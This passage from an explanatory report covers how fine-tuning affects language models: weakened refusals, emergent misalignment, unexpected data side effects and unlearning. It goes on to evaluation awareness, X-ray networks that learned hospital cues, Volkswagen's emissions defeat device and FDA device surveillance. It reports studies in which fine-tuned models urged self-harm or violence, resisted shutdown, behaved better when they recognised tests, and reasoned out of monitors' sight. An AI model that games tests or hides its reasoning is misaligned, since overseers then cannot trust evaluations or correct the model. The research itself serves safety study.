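The fine-tuned models still represented the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it had less influence on their answers. The researchers trained a probe, like those used on the Othello network, on each original model and applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. In all 138, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, with an AUC of at least 0.9987.

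Repairing a fine-tuned model's refusals may therefore not require retraining. *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026) proposes copying the internal pattern behind refusals from the original model into the fine-tuned one. However, this requires the parameters of both models, which a vendor may not want to share.

### Emergent misalignment

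Weakened refusals matter mainly when somebody asks for something harmful. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) found a stranger effect in *Emergent Misalignment*, a version of which *Nature* published in January 2026. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with insecure code without warning. The model then gave malicious answers to some questions unrelated to programming. It told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money and argued for wiping out humanity.

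The size of the effect depends heavily on which questions the model is asked. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original team measured a 20% rate of misaligned answers on eight questions chosen for their interesting results, but only 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. In the control experiments, secure code did not cause the effect, and neither did insecure code that the user had requested for a computer security class. The model seems to have learned from the apparent intention behind the code rather than from the code itself.

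Training on bad advice has the same effect, which makes the finding more relevant to hospitals and banks. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, generated correct and incorrect answers in eight subjects, including health, law and personal finance. Every incorrect set made GPT-4o broadly misaligned, and none of the correct sets did. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly worse effect than obviously wrong advice, and it is also harder to catch. With health advice, mild misalignment appeared when a quarter of the answers were wrong. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), models trained on bad advice and tested on other subjects gave misaligned answers 26.8% of the time after medical advice, 34.5% after financial advice and 27.3% after sports advice.

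Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, but among 12 open models trained on insecure code, only two showed it in both runs, each with more than 200 billion parameters. When the team trained the models on reckless medical advice instead, all 12 became misaligned by the team's measure. Many of the test questions were about safety and harm, which the medical training data directly concerned, so this result is less surprising. Only seven of the 12 also became less truthful in general.

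Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, dealt with this overlap by dropping test questions from the same subject as the training data. They trained eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and discrimination. If a model shows a behaviour at rate *r* before fine-tuning and *r′* after, their score is

Δ = (*r′* − *r*)/(1 − *r*),

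so a rise from 50% to 75% counts as 0.5, half of the possible deterioration. Average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565. The worst-affected model had only 14 billion parameters, and size had no clear relation to the score, which conflicts with the pattern that Schreiber and Goldstein found. Matched controls, trained on the same questions with good answers, barely changed.

The study also found that testing a model using only the eight questions from the original work can miss real changes. Models trained on insecure code gave no misaligned answers to those questions on average, but their discrimination scores rose by 0.18.

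Some results make the effect look more fragile. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports that changing the format of the training data reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average. In five of the seven affected insecure-code runs, Schreiber and Goldstein could have stopped training before misalignment appeared and still kept at least 90% of the intended skill. For GPT-4o, whose intermediate versions they could not inspect, a much lower learning rate removed 76.5% of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of the skill. But when models were trained on medical advice, no stopping point both avoided misalignment and kept 90% of the skill. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues also tried different learning schedules and found no strong cases where a model learned the narrow data equally well but stayed better aligned.

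Retraining on good data quickly reduces visible misalignment. About 120 examples of secure code reduced GPT-4o's misaligned answers to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues suspect that data from another subject mainly suppresses the problem. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) collects similar cases. In one, three common repairs reduced misalignment overall, but some remained when prompts contained particular cues, including harmless ones. A repaired tool could therefore pass its safety test and then misbehave when a routine letter contains such a cue.

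### Side effects from ordinary data

Training data can have odd effects even when nothing in it is bad. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes a model that was trained to give 19th-century bird names and began to behave as if it lived in the 19th century.

Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, built an automated search that produced 6,575 datasets like this, most with about 150 questions and answers. One set contains everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it apologises over and over when a user criticises it. The search used a very small model, and 72% of the datasets had their side effect in all five other models the team tried.

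Reading the data does not reliably reveal the problem. Ye and colleagues asked machine learning researchers to choose which of eight behaviours a dataset would cause, and their answers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A leading language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86%, partly because it often chose resistance to being shut down, which was a common side effect. Ye and colleagues searched for datasets that had such effects, so their collection does not show how often ordinary company data has them. Many of the effects were modest, and some did not reappear when the team repeated the training.

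Still, it has happened in a commercial product. Ye and colleagues describe a business-skills dataset that made Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, a general model, more dishonest. The problem came to light after deployment, and Anthropic left the data out of the next version, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 reports much better honesty when the model works through long tasks with tools, but somewhat less resistance to malicious instructions hidden in material it reads. Many other things changed between the versions, so neither difference can be confidently attributed to the dataset.

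### Disposition and capability

Most of these results concern disposition, meaning what a model tends to do, rather than capability. GPT-4o could already write insecure code and threatening prose before fine-tuning. In the study by Domingues and colleagues, the models became worse behaved but not noticeably more able. Their average scores on tests of knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions changed by between −6.7 and +1.3 percentage points. The model whose ability fell most was also the most misaligned, so some of its bad answers may just have been mistakes.

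Fine-tuning adds knowledge of the intended task, but there is little evidence that it adds much else. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) describes training a language model to match terms from the Gene Ontology, a standard catalogue of what genes do, with their identification codes. After training, the model gave the correct code for 5.8% of the 379 terms that it had originally got wrong and that were left out of the training data. Almost all of these gains came from terms whose code the model had occasionally produced before training, when its answers were sampled more randomly. The gain on the other 338 terms was negligible.

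To a hospital or bank, a change in what a model is willing to do can look exactly like a new capability. If a complaint sorter used to decline to write computer code and now writes it on request, its users will think it has learned to program. In fact, it already could, and retraining made it stop declining. A fine-tuned tool is probably more likely to surprise people this way than by learning a general skill from a few thousand local records.

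### Can an ability be removed?

Unlearning is further training that aims to remove a particular ability or body of knowledge. Testing whether it worked is hard, because a model that recovers after retraining may have learned the material again. To rule this out, Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, retrained models on some of the facts that unlearning had supposedly removed, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be inferred from the first group. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy, so most of the knowledge must still have been in them.

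Leaving the material out of the original training works better than adding safeguards afterwards. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, removed text relevant to biological weapons from the data before training models with 6.9 billion parameters. The filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (word fragments) of the missing material, over ten times more than models with safeguards added afterwards, and they lost no measurable ability on unrelated subjects. But they could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. The filtering took less than 1% of the training computation, but it only helps developers that train a model from the beginning, so a hospital that starts from a finished model cannot use it.

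A more basic problem is that filtering suits a subject someone can define, such as biological weapons, but general competence isn't a subject. A model that summarises clinical notes needs to read, follow instructions and write clear sentences. Those same skills let it write a poem or a phishing email, so no filter could remove its ability to write those without also removing its ability to summarise notes.

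Distillation avoids some of this by training a new, usually smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If the new model starts from random parameters and learns only from the larger model's stroke labels, it would probably have little more general ability than a network trained on radiologists' labels. But to save data and computation, a developer may instead start from a small general model, which already has general abilities.

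Distillation can also pass on traits that nobody intended to copy. In subliminal learning, a model picks up a preference from another model's outputs even though the outputs never mention it. Wang, Xu and colleagues tested such datasets after removing anything visibly related to the target preference. One dataset raised the rate at which a model named Ronald Reagan as its favourite leader from 9.4% to 98.4%. But the method is erratic, and a dataset meant to promote New York City cut the model's preference for it from 75.8% to 3.4%. These results concern preferences rather than skills, so they do not show that distillation unintentionally transfers general competence.

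### Retraining on local data

Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a vendor's language model on 1,600 of its own discharge summaries. With an adapter, this might take an hour or two on one chip. The summaries improve, and the model can probably still do almost everything it could do before. Its refusals may be weaker, and its behaviour on other subjects may have shifted, but the hospital would not learn this by checking summaries. The vendor's safety tests can't rule out these changes either, because the vendor ran them on the model before the hospital fine-tuned it.

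Flaws in the local data can affect more than the model's accuracy. A bank might fine-tune a model on years of old replies to customers, some of which misled people about fees. The misleading replies are closer than ordinary clerical errors to the subtly bad advice in the experiments, although none of these studies tested real bank letters. Correcting or removing them would be sensible, but the bank would also need to test the finished model, because even specialists do poorly at predicting side effects from the data.

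A reasonable precaution is for the hospital or bank to keep the vendor's original model and give it and the retrained version the same out-of-scope probes, which are test inputs outside the tool's intended purpose. It would have to repeat this after every retraining, since another run on the same data can turn out differently. It should also test the model without its usual filters, because they can hide nearly everything that retraining has changed.

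## Could a narrow tool recognise that it is being tested?

A narrow tool built on a general language model could plausibly recognise a test, because such models have learned a lot about AI evaluation and fine-tuning usually does not remove that knowledge. An image or sensor model has no such knowledge, but it can still respond differently to test data that differs detectably from ordinary data. The experiments on language models used general models rather than finished hospital or bank tools, so applying the results to those tools takes some guesswork.

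### The parts of situational awareness

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) divides situational awareness into self-knowledge, recognising one's setting, and acting on both. Suppose a bank's auditors test its complaint sorter on 200 old letters. To recognise the audit and react to it, the model would need the information that it is a language model and that people test such models. It would also have to detect from the letters that this batch is a test, and sort them differently for that reason. "Knowledge" here means information that affects the output, and does not imply consciousness.

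*Taken out of context* (Berglund et al., 2023) tested whether language models can use facts they saw only in training, which is one part of this ability. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, including Pangolin, which answers every question in German. They then asked the models to reply as Pangolin in prompts that did not mention German, so the models had to act on the description they had learned. A harder version named only the company behind the chatbot, so the models had to connect two facts. Larger models were more accurate. None of these models recognised a real test, but a model with this skill could apply something it had read about an evaluation, even if the prompt did not include that information.

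Laine and colleagues followed in 2024 with the Situational Awareness Dataset, which has seven categories of question. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), models have to report facts about themselves, recognise text they wrote, identify the setting they are in, and follow instructions that depend on self-knowledge. One item tells the model to answer in one language if it is an AI and in another if it isn't. All 16 models that Laine and colleagues tested beat chance, but even the best, Claude 3 Opus, scored far below people on some tasks. Chat models did better than the base models they came from. *AwarenessBench* (2026) includes a task in which models must distinguish between training, evaluation and deployment.

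### How well current models recognise tests

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured evaluation awareness in 12 recent language models. They collected 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, mostly chats and coding sessions. Each model read a transcript and answered up to five questions about where it came from. If *v*ₖ is 1 when the model answers "evaluation" to question *k* and 0 otherwise, the transcript's score is the average over all *K* questions:

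P(eval) = (*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … + *v*ₖ)/*K*.

The AUC, the same measure as in the X-ray studies, ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model in each commercial family did best.

The models also raised many false alarms. A side experiment used only real coding sessions, which a perfect judge would have scored at zero. The average score was 0.41 when Claude Opus 4.5 had written the answers, and higher for sessions written by GPT and Gemini models. The researchers think their method gives an upper bound on awareness, because a model that can't identify a test when asked directly is unlikely to do so unprompted.

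The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has studied what models do unprompted. Its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the team expected. In one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

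The 96% figure is high, but it counts runs in which the model considered the possibility of a test, not necessarily runs in which it concluded that it was being tested. All the runs were tests, so the figure can't show how well the model distinguishes tests from real use. A model that suspected a test every time, including in real use, would score 100% without being able to tell the two apart.

Written reasoning is also an incomplete record. AISI found that, without writing down any steps, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Such a model could presumably also recognise a test without saying so in writing. Anthropic therefore also looks inside its models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the company's finding that, in 43% of audit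 transcripts for Mythos 5.2, internal readings linked awareness of a test to something the model chose to do, up from 32–36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little indication of how the choices changed, or by how much.

Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to near the American level in a few months. A vendor that builds a tool on an up-to-date model from either country should probably assume that the model has some evaluation awareness.

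### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model may recognise a test without changing its behaviour. To check whether its behaviour changes, researchers add a sentence to the prompt and compare the results with and without it. The table combines tentative results from peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026) with a broader study by Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026).

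| Models | Added statement | What the researchers counted | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (peralice) | This is part of a benchmark | Runs with a shortcut | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (peralice) | This is part of a benchmark | Runs with a shortcut | 34% | 7% |
| 35 open models (Nayan and colleagues) | A grader will assess the response | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.0% | 13.2% |
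| 35 open models (Nayan and colleagues) | The situation is real | Compliance with harmful requests | 18.0% | 12.2% |

Fable 5.2 behaved much better when told about the benchmark, while its predecessor hardly changed. The open models were more careful when told that someone would grade them, and slightly more careful than that when told that the situation was real. Their behaviour looks more like a response to any hint that the answer matters than a response to tests in particular.

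A recognisable test can also make a tool look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), a study from OpenAI, compared six models in safety tests and in comparable real work. All six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct purpose of the evaluation shifted its results substantially in one direction, and telling it an incorrect purpose shifted them substantially in the other. The models with the largest gaps between tests and real work also stated a wrong purpose most often in their reasoning. Underestimating a tool is less dangerous than overestimating it, but the hospital would still have an inaccurate result.

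Tests of whether two Claude models would sabotage safety research gave reassuring results, but AISI researchers wrote that they couldn't rule out an effect of test awareness. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recounts that one outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

### Small and specialised models

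Many narrow tools use models far smaller than these, and the evidence on smaller models is more reassuring. Nayan and colleagues tested 37 open models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Those with up to two billion performed close to chance. The best of the 37 had an AUC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for people.

Researchers disagree about what drives the ability. Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, looked inside 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters. For each layer, they averaged the model's internal activity on test-like prompts (*m*ₜ) and on ordinary ones (*m*ₒ), and took the direction between the two averages:

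*v* = (*m*ₜ − *m*ₒ)/|*m*ₜ − *m*ₒ|.

They then tested how well activity along *v* separated new prompts of the two kinds. The separation grew steadily with model size. Nayan and colleagues found that size mattered less. Ten times as many parameters added only about 0.07 to the AUC, while training a model to follow instructions added between 0.05 and 0.17.

The second account seems more convincing. Chaudhary and colleagues studied only instruction-tuned models, so they couldn't measure the effect of instruction tuning. They also left out the Qwen family, which didn't follow their trend, and they measured distance from an AUC of 0.5 in either direction, so a probe that got the settings consistently backwards would count as a strong signal. If Nayan and colleagues are right, a small instruction-tuned model may be more test-aware than a larger one that has only learned to continue text. This matters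 for narrow tools because their makers tend to choose instruction-tuned models.

Much of this apparent awareness may be sensitivity to format. Nayan and colleagues also wrote some real requests like exam questions and some test questions casually. On these prompts, the score of one model with nine billion parameters fell from 0.676 to 0.508, about chance, because it had been recognising the exam format. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that six models with 7 to 49 billion parameters all distinguish test prompts from deployment prompts internally, with an AUC above 0.7. But as with race in X-rays, the models may encode this distinction without using it.

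Sensitivity to format alone could undermine monitoring. If a hospital's quarterly test cases are tidier than its real notes, a model could treat them differently even if it has no concept of a test.

### Models that describe their own training

Specialisation can also give a model information about itself. In *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned models on examples of one behaviour, such as choosing the riskier of two financial options, without describing it. The models could then describe the behaviour themselves. One trained to write insecure code, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment, described its code as insecure. Some models could report whether they had a behaviour that appears only with a particular trigger, even when the trigger was absent, but by default they couldn't state what the trigger was.

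A very small adapter is enough to produce these self-descriptions. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) repeated the experiments with a rank-1 adapter on a single layer, and the models described themselves about as well as after rank-32 training of every layer, with a small gap on one task. In the earlier example of a 4,096-by-4,096 layer, a rank-1 adapter would have only 8,192 numbers. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) summarises a likely explanation, which is that the adapter pushes the model's internal activity in roughly the same direction whatever the input, so the push is also there when somebody asks the model about itself.

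This suggests that a simple check would be to ask a fine-tuned tool what it tends to do. A surprising answer would be a good reason to investigate, but an unremarkable one would be little reassurance. According to the same summary, self-description gets weaker when a behaviour depends on a trigger, as it does when the behaviour appears only in tests or only outside them.

### What a narrow tool would need

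A tool can behave differently in tests only if some cue distinguishes tests from real use and its training has made it respond to that cue. Full situational awareness is one way to meet these conditions, but it is not required.

Most of what the complaint sorter would need to recognise a test comes from its base model, which was presumably trained on text about audits, benchmarks and AI safety tests. Training on letters wouldn't remove that knowledge. But the sorter may lack cues, because in service it receives one letter at a time with the same instruction, and a well-made test would look exactly the same. Invented customers or out-of-date prices might reveal the test, especially if the tool can also look up accounts. Even if it identified a likely test, it could act on that only by choosing a different one of its six categories.

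This kind of tool may be more likely to mistake real work for a test than a test for real work. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues dropped a question used in earlier research because it assumed that real requests always come from people, and so mislabelled automated work such as sorting emails. A complaint sorter does only automated work. If its model treats all of that work as a test, its behaviour in tests would at least match its behaviour in service, but the bank would be relying on a mistake that the next version might not make.

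An image model such as the stroke detector has none of this background, but it can be very good at identifying where a picture came from.

### X-ray networks that identified the hospital

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained to identify which of three American hospital systems a chest X-ray came from. It correctly identified the source of 99.95% of new images from the National Institutes of Health, 99.98% from Mount Sinai in New York and 95.6% from Indiana. A second network correctly identified whether each of 6,254 test images from Mount Sinai came from an inpatient ward or the emergency department.

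Some cues were obvious once people looked for them. Technicians place a small metal marker in the corner of the picture, and how they do this varies by hospital. Mount Sinai's emergency department used scanners from another manufacturer, whose images the archive stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they later checked the images by hand. Removing the markers wouldn't have solved the problem, because in a sample of NIH images, nearly three quarters of the regions in a picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

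Like the race networks, these were explicitly trained for the task, but Zech and colleagues also studied what pneumonia detectors learn. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of those from NIH. The odds of a pneumonia label were therefore 0.342/0.658 ≈ 0.52 at Mount Sinai and 0.012/0.988 ≈ 0.012 at NIH, so for identical-looking lungs, the odds are about 43 times as high if the image comes from Mount Sinai. Training a network to minimise its errors rewards it for using this difference. Ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861.

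The team then varied the difference in pneumonia rates between the two hospitals, using 10,000 patients from each. When the rates were equal, the network scored 0.739 on new images from those hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new images from those hospitals and 0.641 on images from Indiana. The network had apparently learned to use the hospital as evidence of disease, which improved its test results but made it less useful elsewhere.

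No network in the study had a concept of a hospital, let alone of a test. But if a maker checks its product every year on the same stored images from one hospital, a network like these could give systematically different answers on those images than on images from current patients. The annual result would then describe only how the tool behaves on the stored images, even though nobody intended to mislead anyone.

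### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known machines that behaved differently in tests were Volkswagen cars. Engineers deliberately programmed this behaviour; the software did not learn it. The case is still a useful precedent because it shows how long official testing can miss such behaviour, and that software can behave this way without understanding what a regulator is.

American regulators tested car emissions in a laboratory, where the driven wheels turned on rollers while a driver followed a fixed, published pattern of speeds. According to the notice of violation that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sent Volkswagen in September 2015, software in some of its cars detected these tests by monitoring steering wheel position, speed, how long the engine had been running and air pressure. On rollers, a car follows the prescribed speeds while nobody steers. When the readings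 matched the official procedure, the software ran the emission controls fully. At other times it made them less effective, and emissions of nitrogen oxides rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

The official tests were accurate, but they missed this because they measured the car only under test conditions. Repeating them more often or using better instruments would have produced the same clean result. The notice covered about 482,000 diesel cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2015, so the method of evading the tests had worked for years.

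The discovery was accidental. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure how diesel cars performed on American roads. In 2013, the engineers put portable instruments in three cars and drove them around California, taking one as far as Seattle. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the limit for nitrogen oxides, and the other emitted 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed when California's regulator tested them in its laboratory.

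The engineers found the discrepancy by measuring the same quantity in both settings, which didn't require them to know about the software or guess its cues. Regulators still waited over a year for an explanation. Volkswagen first blamed technical faults and carried out a recall. It admitted the truth only after California's regulator tested the repaired cars and found that they still emitted too much.

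It is plausible, though still conjecture, that a tool could learn this behaviour in training. If developers rewarded an engine controller for low emissions only on the official driving pattern and for good fuel economy everywhere else, it could learn the same switch without anyone programming it. The X-ray networks learned to use the hospital as a cue for much the same reason, since doing so improved their results in training.

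### Scheduled tests and ordinary operation

Scheduled tests lose value if a tool can distinguish them from normal work, and this holds whether it does so through situational awareness, a difference in format or a metal marker. Nayan and colleagues express the problem as a gap,

SVG = |*S*₁ − *S*₂|,

where *S*₁ and *S*₂ are the same safety measure in two settings that differ only in how much they resemble an evaluation. Suppose a triage tool misses 5% of strokes in its quarterly test and 12% in routine care. The gap is seven percentage points. Making the test ten times larger would give the hospital a more precise estimate of the 5% and leave it just as ignorant of the 12%.

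Evidence from ordinary operation remains useful because it records what the hospital wants to know. A diagnosis confirmed a week later doesn't depend on whether the tool's model recognised a test. The large developers are also moving towards using this kind of evidence. Hsu and Arnesen write that OpenAI has started to track the gap between tests and production directly, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment.

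Evidence from routine use has its own weaknesses. Confirmed outcomes arrive late or, for many patients and loan applicants, never. Routine records also don't show abilities that nobody has a reason to use. Monitoring can also become a cue for the tool. OpenAI, for example, found that its agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told they were being monitored. Fixed tests are still the easiest way to compare two versions of a tool on identical cases, so a sensible hospital would keep them and try to explain any disagreement with routine results.

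## Would medical device surveillance notice?

Medical device surveillance would probably miss an unplanned ability unless it hurt somebody or made the tool worse at its declared job. The American, European and British systems rely heavily on reports of harm and malfunction, and a tool that can do more than its label describes hasn't malfunctioned. Extra abilities are easier to notice in language-based tools, but many of those in hospitals don't count as medical devices.

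### From a radiologist's remark to a recall

Suppose a radiologist notices that the stroke tool keeps sending alerts for tumours. The radiologist tells the imaging manager, who may or may not email the maker. The maker must record complaints, decide which to investigate, and decide which events the law requires it to report to the FDA. These reports are normally due within 30 days of the maker learning of the event, and they go into a public database called MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience). If the reports or the maker's own tests show a fault, the maker may recall the product, which for software can mean correcting it rather than removing it.

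The manufacturer controls most of this process. According to RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, manufacturers send more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE. RAPS also describes a *BMJ* study, led by Alexander Everhart, which found that nearly 30% of the reports from a three-and-a-half-year period were late or lacked the dates needed to tell.

Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) explain in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* that makers must report deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. The federal regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet the device's performance specifications or otherwise perform as intended, and the specifications include whatever the label claims.

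An extra ability that nobody uses is therefore not reportable, because it has hurt nobody and the tool still meets its specifications. The tumour flags are slightly closer to being reportable because a false alarm is an error, but an unnecessary look at a scan is unlikely to kill or seriously injure anyone. The maker could reasonably file the radiologist's remark as a routine complaint about false alarms and raise the threshold for sending an alert. The maker would then have hidden the evidence without investigating why the model responds to tumours.

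If physicians came to rely on the tumour flags and the tool then missed a tumour, the delayed diagnosis might seriously injure a patient. That event could be reportable, since reportable causes include user error. But MAUDE would record it as an injury, and the extra ability would appear only in the free-text description, if the person writing it mentioned it.

### What the reports on AI devices contain

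Babic and colleagues studied 823 AI devices and the 943 reports linked to them between 2010 and 2023. Two products, a laboratory machine that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor that works with a smartphone, account for 594 of the reports. Most of those reports concern misidentified microbes and wrong glucose readings. The researchers warn against concluding that these products are bad, because their makers may be more diligent about reporting, and MAUDE does not record how often people use a device.

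The reports also lack detail. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, 32% lacked its date and 30% lacked the reporter's occupation. For medical devices overall, these details were missing from 90.1%, 21.9% and 12.7% of reports, respectively. Location matters more for AI than for most products, because a model may work well in one hospital and badly in another.

MAUDE sorts events into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. About 91% of the AI reports were malfunctions, and only two were deaths. The family in one case later said the death was unrelated to the device, and nothing indicated that the device was involved in the other. Babic and colleagues argue that well-known problems with AI, such as poor performance in a new population, do not fit the idea of a malfunction. The American Hospital Association has made a similar complaint to the FDA, according to RAPS's *Industry groups urge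 FDA to use existing controls to monitor AI-assisted devices*. If the database has no suitable category for a familiar problem like performance drift, it is even less likely to reveal capability drift, which few people are looking for.

Recalls are a check on how many faults the reports catch. In *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) followed 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. They searched for each device by name in MAUDE and in the safety notices that makers had issued in 18 European countries. Makers had recalled 43 of the devices, after a median of 458 days on the market. The search found nothing on 826 devices, but makers had recalled 22 of those. So for about half of the recalled devices, either the fault was found another way, such as through the maker's own testing, or the search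 missed the relevant reports.

Low rates of reported problems are hard to interpret. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* found that 5.2% of AI devices cleared by July 2023 had reported adverse events and 5.8% had been recalled. Both rates are lower than those for other devices that took the same route to market. AI devices may be safer, perhaps because most of them only analyse images, or their failures may be harder to recognise.

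The most encouraging evidence for detecting unplanned abilities comes from reports of usage problems, where people had not used the product as its maker expected. Ren and colleagues found such reports for 31 devices. Makers had recalled 12 of them (39%), compared with 31 of the other 872 (4%). After adjusting for other characteristics, they estimated that a usage problem roughly tripled the rate of recall, although the data were too sparse to exclude no effect (the 95% interval ran from 0.97 to 10.71 times). So surveillance does sometimes pick up unexpected use. If staff discovered that a tool could do something extra and started relying on it, the evidence would most likely appear in these reports. But most usage problems are probably ordinary mistakes, and the FDA couldn't distinguish the two from the category alone.

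### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

MAUDE covers problems that arise after a device's release, and separate rules govern the changes its maker makes. When a maker first applies to sell a device, it can submit a predetermined change control plan that describes future changes and how it will test them. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the maker can make any change consistent with it without a new application. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, dates the first plans to 2020, several years before Congress authorised them.

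One example is the update plan for UpDoc, a diabetes app that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A clinician sets an insulin treatment plan, and the patient reports blood glucose readings by voice or text and receives dosing instructions. Under the update plan, according to the FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the maker may change the default glucose range, add insulin products, add dosing features such as carbohydrate counting, support languages such as Spanish and Mandarin, and accept data from new sources. The updated software must pass every automated test, and the same inputs must always produce the same dose.

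These conditions protect the declared function well but do much less to limit, or even describe, what else the software can do. If a language model conducts the conversations, it could probably handle Spanish before anyone "added" it, so this change would give users access to a capability the model already had. The plan classifies the change as a user interface improvement, along with changes to icons and screen layouts. That is reasonable for a translation feature that the maker has planned and will test, but the listed checks do not include asking the conversation software about anything besides diabetes.

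The listed changes do not include replacing the language model. Outside the plan, a maker needs a new clearance for a major change in intended use, or for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. The maker is the first to judge whether a change meets either condition, and might reasonably decide that a more capable model meets neither if it performs the same declared task equally well. The FDA would then not learn about the new model until an inspection or the next application. Plans could be extended to cover such replacements, but Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out that changes to generative AI are hard to specify in advance.

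### Has the FDA authorised a language-model device?

The FDA's public list of AI devices had 1,614 entries after its 4 September 2026 update, according to the software vendor IntuitionLabs. The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* gives the previous year's total as 1,451 and reports that no authorised device uses generative AI or a large language model. In September 2026, a government spokesperson also told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised a device with generative AI. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* says only that the agency does not appear to have done so.

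UpDoc's maker seems to contradict them. The company announced in June 2026 that its cleared product uses language models that talk to patients, according to Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026). *The Weekly Inference*, a newsletter from the law firm Steptoe, explains that the language model handles the conversation while a locked algorithm sets the dose. The FDA's decision summary describes a "Conversation Service" but never mentions AI or a language model.

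Both accounts are probably right. The FDA regulates what a product does for a medical purpose, and in UpDoc the regulated part is a dose calculation that involves no generative AI. So if the company's description is accurate, the FDA has cleared a product that contains a language model, but it has not authorised one in which the language model itself makes the medical decision.

The more worrying problem for monitoring is that the public record doesn't reveal what is inside the product. The FDA compiles its *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List* by looking for AI-related terms in public summaries, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. UpDoc's summary contains no such terms, so this method would presumably miss it. In a 2025 version of the list, the agency said it planned to identify devices with language models in a future update and encouraged makers to include this information in their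 summaries. A hospital that read only UpDoc's summary would have no reason to test the device for general abilities.

### The FDA's 2026 discussion paper

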